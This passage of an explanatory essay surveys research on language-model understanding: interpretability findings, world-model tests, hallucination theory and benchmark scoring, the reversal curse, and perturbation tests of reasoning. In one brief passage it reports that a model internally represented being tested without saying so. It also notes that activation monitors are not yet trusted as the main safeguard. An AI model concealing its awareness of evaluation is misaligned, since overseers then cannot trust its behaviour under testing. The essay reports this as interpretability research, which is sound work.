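The network then gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point it has reached. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock, score 0.87. With 113 hours, the neighbours score more than 0.998. To separate them, the network adds up the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. A second 12-hour clock that runs five times as fast has this effect:

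| Hours from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the slow clock | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the fast clock | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the next best grows from 0.13 to 1. The real network used five speeds.

At various points in training, the researchers switched off the parts that did the trigonometry and, in separate tests, everything else. This showed that the general method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when the network discarded those answers.

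Grokking occurred only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours one compact rule over thousands of stored answers. A strong penalty of the same kind made the Waterbirds network worse at recognising birds on unusual backgrounds. The penalty favours whichever solution fits the training data with small weights. In modular addition that solution was apparently the rule, whereas on Waterbirds a shortcut was available that needed only small weights.

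### Concepts and steps in Claude

Researchers can probe an Othello model for each of the board's 64 squares, but nobody has a list of everything a commercial model might represent. Researchers therefore often train another network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They then check which inputs activate each feature.

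Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

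Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to activate "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore worked out the state on the way to its answer. But the tracing also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which skips the state. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successful cases may not be typical.

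### An impossible map of Manhattan

Nearly perfect predictions do not guarantee a coherent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a very tall version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns. The columns rarely fill up, so a model that treats all seven as legal on every turn almost never proposes an illegal move, even though it does not track the board.

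They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different situations, the model should recognise continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

The researchers trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn and usually found a valid route to the destination, but they did badly on the stricter tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some with impossible orientations and some crossing over other streets.

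These errors mattered when the model had to take a detour. Forcing a model trained on shortest routes to take an unexpected turn 1% of the time reduced its success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. About a third of 40-turn journeys would include at least one such detour, so a single detour would usually have been enough to make the model fail.

A model trained on random journeys handled detours much better, although its map was not coherent either. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, and the one trained on random games did well on the stricter tests, while the one trained on championship games did not. Expert games and shortest routes are a small, selective part of all possible games and routes, so a model can predict them well without having learned the rest. This resembles the shortcut opportunities in image datasets, where unusual combinations were rare or missing.

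### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts planets' paths has learned the law behind them. They trained a language model on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is

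*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The model's forces were wrong. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, it returned expressions that looked nothing like Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned rules specific to its prediction task.

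The result shows that the model did not have Newton's law in a form it could readily reuse, but it may still have had some world model. A planet in a simple system follows an ellipse, and Kepler described how planets move along their ellipses decades before Newton explained why. A network that inferred the ellipse from earlier positions could predict later ones without representing force or mass. It would have a general account of orbits that was of little use for answering a question about forces.

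### The same picture from different networks

A perfect output does not show how orderly the computation behind it is. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained others by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

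The outputs were practically identical, but the networks responded differently when the researchers changed individual weights. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight might open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured, entangled representation, and suggest that large models may have it too, which could harm their ability to generalise and learn new things.

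For large models, this is a hypothesis. The experiment used tiny networks that each produce one image, and representing a mouth separately doesn't help such a network if it never has to draw another skull. Training on varied data could favor separate representations more strongly. Othello-GPT was also trained by gradient descent, and researchers can flip the discs it represents one at a time.

### General and crude mechanisms side by side

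Beckmann and Queloz match such findings to their three tiers of mechanistic understanding. The Golden Gate Bridge feature illustrates having a concept, Othello-GPT illustrates connecting concepts into facts and updating them as things change, and the modular-addition network illustrates finding a principle.

They argue that models meet these standards in some cases, but that cruder mechanisms run alongside the better ones in a "motley mix". When one Claude model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. Another responds to the name and promotes basketball, and the two pathways together produce the answer.

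Sometimes a cruder mechanism overrides a more accurate one. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, whatever the argument is about. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the statements are, outweighed the logical one.

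Another study measured how much a model's average error changes when its weights change slightly. Weights that many inputs rely on affect this average more than weights that serve only a few cases. Removing the parts with small effects made the model worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. This suggests that memorised material and more general skills are at least partly separate.

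The line between crude and general rules is not always clear. The narrow rules that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found seem to belong at the crude end of the scale. But Beckmann and Queloz note that some of the mechanisms large models use for ordinary addition compute the remainder after division by 2 or by 10. These mechanisms give the correct remainder for every sum. Whether a collection of such rules is a shortcut depends on whether it fails on some range of numbers, not on how many rules it contains.

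Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even a model's broad success cannot show which mechanisms produced its answers. People also use rules of thumb, but they can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. To Beckmann and Queloz, models seem to lack the central control to do this.

### Do text and image models converge?

If models represent the world, those trained on different kinds of data might come to represent it in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They gave about a thousand Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image, they listed the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the listed captions belonged to the listed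 images.

The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between one and two shared items out of ten. Unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.01, so the agreement is real but modest. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

Critics question both the measurement and the conclusion. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that some common measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. After correcting for this, it finds that different models still place the same items close together, but that most of the evidence for broader convergence disappears. Placing the same items together may also require little more than recognising their topic, since a photograph of a bridge resembles other photographs of bridges, and its caption resembles their captions.

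Even so, the overlap is evidence that text carries information about how things look, as Piantadosi and Hill argued. It does not show that the models are converging on a representation of the world itself, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and both kinds of data therefore reflect what people notice.

### How far the methods reach in late 2026

Nobody has a complete account of how a large model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to explain networks' mechanisms fully, which proved difficult, and now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".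 Without a complete account, researchers can show that a particular mechanism exists in a large model, but they cannot say what share of its answers come from general mechanisms rather than crude ones.

Some researchers are more hopeful about interpreting networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the early evidence about individual neurons. They believed that networks have more concepts than neurons and so pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make individual neurons nearly impossible to interpret. Much of the evidence came from an image network in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and understanding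 single neurons is still far from explaining how billions of weights work together.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. The reconstruction is better when the description preserves more information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

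This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from another tool, which is more reliable than its earlier versions at identifying the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

Such tools are becoming more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

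## Why do language models state falsehoods and contradict themselves?

Language models make several kinds of factual mistakes, with different causes. An error is any wrong output, including a misspelling such as "Greatings". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a plausible title that does not exist, and two also named the wrong university.

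A model is inconsistent when it gives answers that cannot all be true. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. Even without knowing the date, a reader can tell that at least two of those answers are wrong. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as they would be if the model answered "3 July" every time.

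A single falsehood may show only that a model lacks a fact. Inconsistency is more direct evidence about understanding in the behavioural sense, which requires a model's answers to stay the same when a question is reworded.

### Rewording the question

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called ParaRel. It has 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as the link between a person and their place of birth. Each pattern has a gap for the model to fill, and a model is consistent if it fills the gap with the same word in every pattern that has the same meaning. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the consistency score uses only relations with one right answer. If several answers were right, a model could give different ones without contradicting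 itself.

BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, were generally inconsistent. The successors did better than BERT on other language tests but were less consistent. When Elazar and colleagues trained the models further with an additional loss designed to improve consistency, the models became more consistent and also produced more correct facts.

More training data can help too. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on identical examples. Accuracy and consistency rose together, partly because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers that could conflict with its right ones. A model that is right 60% of the time on each of two wordings could be right on one and wrong on the other for up to 80% of questions. At 95% accuracy,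 the maximum is 10%.

Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, cites many studies in which logically equivalent prompts led to different answers. In some, models contradicted their own moral judgements when the prompt was slightly reworded or put in another language. The survey attributes such effects to human biases in the training text, an architecture that processes each word using only the words before it, and ratings from people who are themselves biased. People also answer differently when a question is reframed, so sensitivity to wording alone does not distinguish models from people. Most of the studies also tested models that are now old, and they do not measure how often rewording changes the answers of the leading models of late 2026.

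### The reversal curse

A more striking inconsistency appears when a question reverses the order in which a model learned a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* with fictional celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that a model could not already know the facts or guess them. The researchers then fine-tuned models on sentences about these people. Some people always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne".

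Each description applied to only one person, so anyone who knows which film Daphne Barrington directed also knows who directed it. But if a model had always seen a person's name before their description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one when the researchers gave it the description.

The training method may explain this. When a model is trained to predict the next word in the sentence about Barrington, its weights change so that her name makes the film's title more likely. Her name comes first, so the model never has to predict it from the title. The failure concerns facts stored in the weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, a model can usually answer in either direction, so it does not lack the logic needed for the inference.

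*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which was trained partly to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, scored about 80% on one reversed task. Meta's Llama, which was trained to predict the next word, scored 0%. Changing the way Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points. The two models differ in other ways, but Llama's improvement is good evidence that the training objective is one of the causes.

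Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. Although people write about a well-known fact in both orders, a rare fact may appear only once or twice, always in the same order.

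Their remedy was to train on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact. The sentence about Barrington would become "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". This method gave far better results than ordinary training on reversed questions when both used the same amount of computation, and better results on standard tests when both used the same data.

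These experiments show that a model can store a fact in a form that lets it answer a question in one direction but not in reverse. They date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not measure how often current models fail this way. People have a mild version of the same weakness. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. But a person who has just learned that Barrington directed a film can normally say who directed it.

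### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. It might explain that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then complete a poem with a third line that doesn't rhyme with the first. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "potemkin". Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used the same image for classifiers fooled by adversarial examples.

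Their argument starts from exams, where a teacher can infer a lot about a student's understanding of a concept from a correct definition, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and a good question rules most of them out. The inference fails for a model that misunderstands concepts in ways no person would. To measure this, the researchers ask a model to define concepts, keep only those it defines correctly, and count how often it makes mistakes when using them, for example when recognising instances.

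This measure is better than an ordinary error rate because it excludes concepts the model never learned. But the result has to be compared with guessing, which gets 50% of yes/no questions wrong. A model that gets 25% wrong is therefore halfway to having no usable grasp of the concept.

The measure also does not show why a model failed. A rhyme depends on sound, but a language model reads tokens that do not show how a word sounds, so it could have the right idea of a rhyme scheme and still choose a bad rhyme. The coded sums in an earlier section had a similar problem, because they tested translation along with addition. The premise about people is also questionable. Many students can define the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it, but do not notice when they commit it. The measure is most reliable when a concept is simple enough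 that anyone who can define it can also use it.

Still, what a model says and what it does can differ, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds did not match its computation. A model's good definition of a skill is therefore weak evidence that it has the skill.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

All these failures involve information the model has in some form. Kalai and colleagues also explain errors about facts a model had no chance to learn. Their theory covers base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, and they assume that the training text contains no errors.

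They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then compare two tasks. The first is to generate statements, and *err* is the share that fall in *E*. The second, which they call "Is-It-Valid", is to judge statements from a mixture in which half come from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It counts a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Let *err*<sub>iiv</sub> be the share of statements it misjudges. Then

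*err* ≥ 2 · *err*<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. *δ* measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training source.

The proof is short. A model can misjudge a statement in two ways:

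1. It accepts an error. It must then have given that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the mixture. Every mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice its own weight to *err*.
2. It rejects a valid statement. If the model is calibrated, rejecting many valid statements means that it puts a lot of probability on statements below the threshold. The valid ones among them can hold at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of that probability must be on errors.

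Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the mixture, so the model misclassifies half of it. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it generates a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

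A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text poorly, because people usually state the date there. Standard training also tends to keep *δ* small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. The training that calibrates a base model therefore also makes it produce false statements.

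The proof does not depend on next-word prediction, on any particular architecture, or on meaning. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, in the framework of an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true.

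### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate what proportion of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a base model has no information about. These facts follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should give false answers about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

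The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. New people are still turning up often, and the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is about 200 in 1,000. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many others the model has never seen. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

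The exact theorem subtracts several corrections from the singleton rate. One is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples, this correction is about 12 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8%. With 100 million examples, the correction is 1.5 points and the minimum is about 18%. The researchers also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so a calibrated model doesn't have to do much worse than the minimum.

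Language models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, although the question contains all the information needed. It receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D. Models also repeat false statements from their training text. Neither kind of error follows from the singleton rate, and more reasoning can fix the counting error.

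### What a test pays for a guess

The theory does not imply that hallucination is inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Later stages of training could teach a language model to do something similar, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

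Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. A developer who chooses between two models by their scores will therefore prefer the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined scored answers this way. The tenth could give some credit for expressing uncertainty, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

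They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the instructions. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
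|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |

Some national exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few special tests for hallucination would have little influence compared with all the other benchmarks. Stating *t* in the test also matters, because a model can then adjust its answers to the penalty. If *t* is not stated, a model that often declines to answer may score best at one value of *t*, and a model that rarely declines may score best at another.

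This part of the paper is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. It shows that guessing is the best policy for a model that maximises such scores. It does not show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from benchmarks rather than from human raters who like confident answers or from the first stage of training.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise wrong answers. The first version, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions in six fields, written by a language-model agent from academic and industry sources. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A revised version in October 2026 dropped the questions that had become too easy.

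The company's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or a refusal, when it fails to give the right one. The rates vary widely between models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

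The rate leaves out questions a model answers correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. The published accuracy figures and net scores (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) allow an estimate of the full breakdown for four models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
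|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer false answers, because it answers many more questions correctly. Argon gives the fewest false answers, but it answers only half the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.5, and Fable leads clearly with 67. If each wrong answer lost three points instead, Fable, Carbon and Argon would all score between about 40 and 46, and Opus about 13. The models might have answered more cautiously if they had been told about that penalty.

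The rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing. It leaves out lucky guesses and counts false answers that could reasonably be rated as likely, such as common misconceptions. It also depends on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% on the earlier version of the test, compared with 4% on the new one, so small differences mean little. Contamination probably does not explain the results, because net scores across 86 models were almost the same on the published and secret questions.

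A model's general ability does not explain differences as large as that between 4% and 59%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, far below those of the strongest models. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If GPT-6 Astra had only become more reluctant to answer, its accuracy should have stayed level or fallen.

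This suggests that developers' training choices have a large effect on whether a model admits ignorance, though the figures do not show which choices. Settings also have some effect. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high. Naming the incentive has not removed it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and a year later the company's newest flagship had a higher rate than the model before it.

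### Ignorance and incentives

Better understanding would not help a model give the birthday of a person who is not in its training data. A human expert would not know it either, but would usually say so. The model's mistake in such cases is answering at all, and Argon's low rate shows that training can largely correct this. Models also have some of the information they need to decide when to answer, since earlier research cited by Kalai and colleagues found signals in models' activations that help predict whether an answer is correct.

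Incentives explain the other failures less well. A model that cannot name the director of Barrington's film could more honestly admit this, but it would still have failed to connect a fact it had learned with a question that the fact answers. The same applies to a model that defines a concept and then misuses it. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, these models apparently lacked a unified concept in those cases. However, the evidence comes from older models and particular training methods, and the gains from filling in gaps and from reversed text show that the weakness is not permanent.

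A tester could use Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule to find out whether a model's false answers are guesses, by asking the model the same questions under several stated penalties for mistakes. If the model replaces its false answers with "I don't know" as the penalty rises, but keeps most of its right answers, the false answers were guesses. If it still gives false answers when a mistake loses nine points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, it greatly overestimates its own reliability.

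A low hallucination rate alone is not evidence of understanding. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate or contradict itself. Reasoning problems are a better test in this respect, because the question can contain every fact needed to answer it.

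## Does reasoning fail on unfamiliar problems?

A tester can change the rules of a familiar problem to find out whether a model works out its answers or remembers them. A model with a general method should be able to adapt it to the new rules, while one that relies on remembered answers or steps will tend to give the answer that was right under the old rules. This is a perturbation test, like the edits to sentence pairs described earlier.

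### The same sum in base 10 and base 9

Ordinary arithmetic uses base 10, where a column carries one to the left when it reaches ten. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, and there is no digit 9. In the sum 36 + 47, the right-hand column adds up to thirteen in both bases. In base 10, thirteen is one ten and three, so the answer ends in 3. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four, so the answer ends in 4. The left-hand column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 in both, so the answer is 83 in base 10 and 84 in base 9. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has only memorised that 36 + 47 is 83 will get the base 9 sum wrong.

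Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit sums in base 10 and 1,000 in base 9, and asked it to reason step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether GPT-4 understood what "base 9" meant, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one (in base 9, 40 comes after 38). It got 90% of these right, so most of its trouble was with the addition.

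GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in base 9 or base 11 (56.5%). Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 but rarer in text, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than similarity to base 10. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. GPT-4 either had most of the skill already or could learn it from a few examples, though a gap of more than 11 points remained.

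Wu and colleagues made 11 such tasks, each with a simple check that the model had understood the new rule. Four of GPT-4's results show how much the drop varied:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule, accuracy | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program returns | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
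| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 always correctly identified where the swapped pieces stood, but it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when judging whether a sequence of four moves was legal. It kept most of its accuracy in the logic task.

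A difference in difficulty could hardly explain a drop of 60 points, although the altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves. Sums in base 9, for example, have more digits on average. Models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the altered ones, which suggests that some of the skill transferred, so Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the models only recite. The models they tested date from early 2023.

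### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The common shifts in internet text are 1, the simplest example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, a convention on message boards.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in shift ciphers and told it which shift to use. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with any other shift. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the shift, so a general method that worked for 1 and 3 would have worked for 2. Some of the wrong answers were fluent sentences. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence saying that something "was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait,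 we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The researchers had predicted this pattern from the way language models learn. A system trained to predict text should do better on tasks that are common in text, and when the right answer is likely text, even if the task has an exact procedure. With a common cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A preference for likely text helps in reading bad handwriting, where the letters are ambiguous, but the rules of a cipher fully determine the answer.

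GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often. With numbers, it scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, which are both common, so the difficulty with words was not caused by reversing the order.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It scored nearly the same on the common and rare versions of each task. The difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by giving the model lists in which every word began with "i". Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Training for reasoning thus removed much of the model's dependence on familiar tasks, but less of its dependence on likely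 answers.

### Kiwis, prices and floor areas

GSM8K is a popular collection of school mathematics problems, and many models may have seen its questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It also tested versions with an added statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

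| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The effect of changing names and numbers was small for the stronger models, and researchers dispute whether it was real even for the others. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats each model's score on the original questions as exact. But that score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of more than six points in either direction. Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 for a test that accounts for this uncertainty, and the drops are not statistically significant under that test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this result follows from their critics'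 assumptions, but they prefer their own.

The irrelevant statements had a much larger effect, too large for such a margin to explain. Some are arguably misleading, such as in a problem that asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves". A reader could reasonably think the donation was meant to matter. Other statements are clearly irrelevant. When a problem gave current prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Seeing eight worked examples of the same problem without the irrelevant statement did not help most models, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

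Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Their results for longer problems fit this less well. When they added two relevant conditions to each problem, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% for Gemma2-9b-it and from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. But o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly more than on the shorter version. It handled relevant extra conditions better than irrelevant ones.

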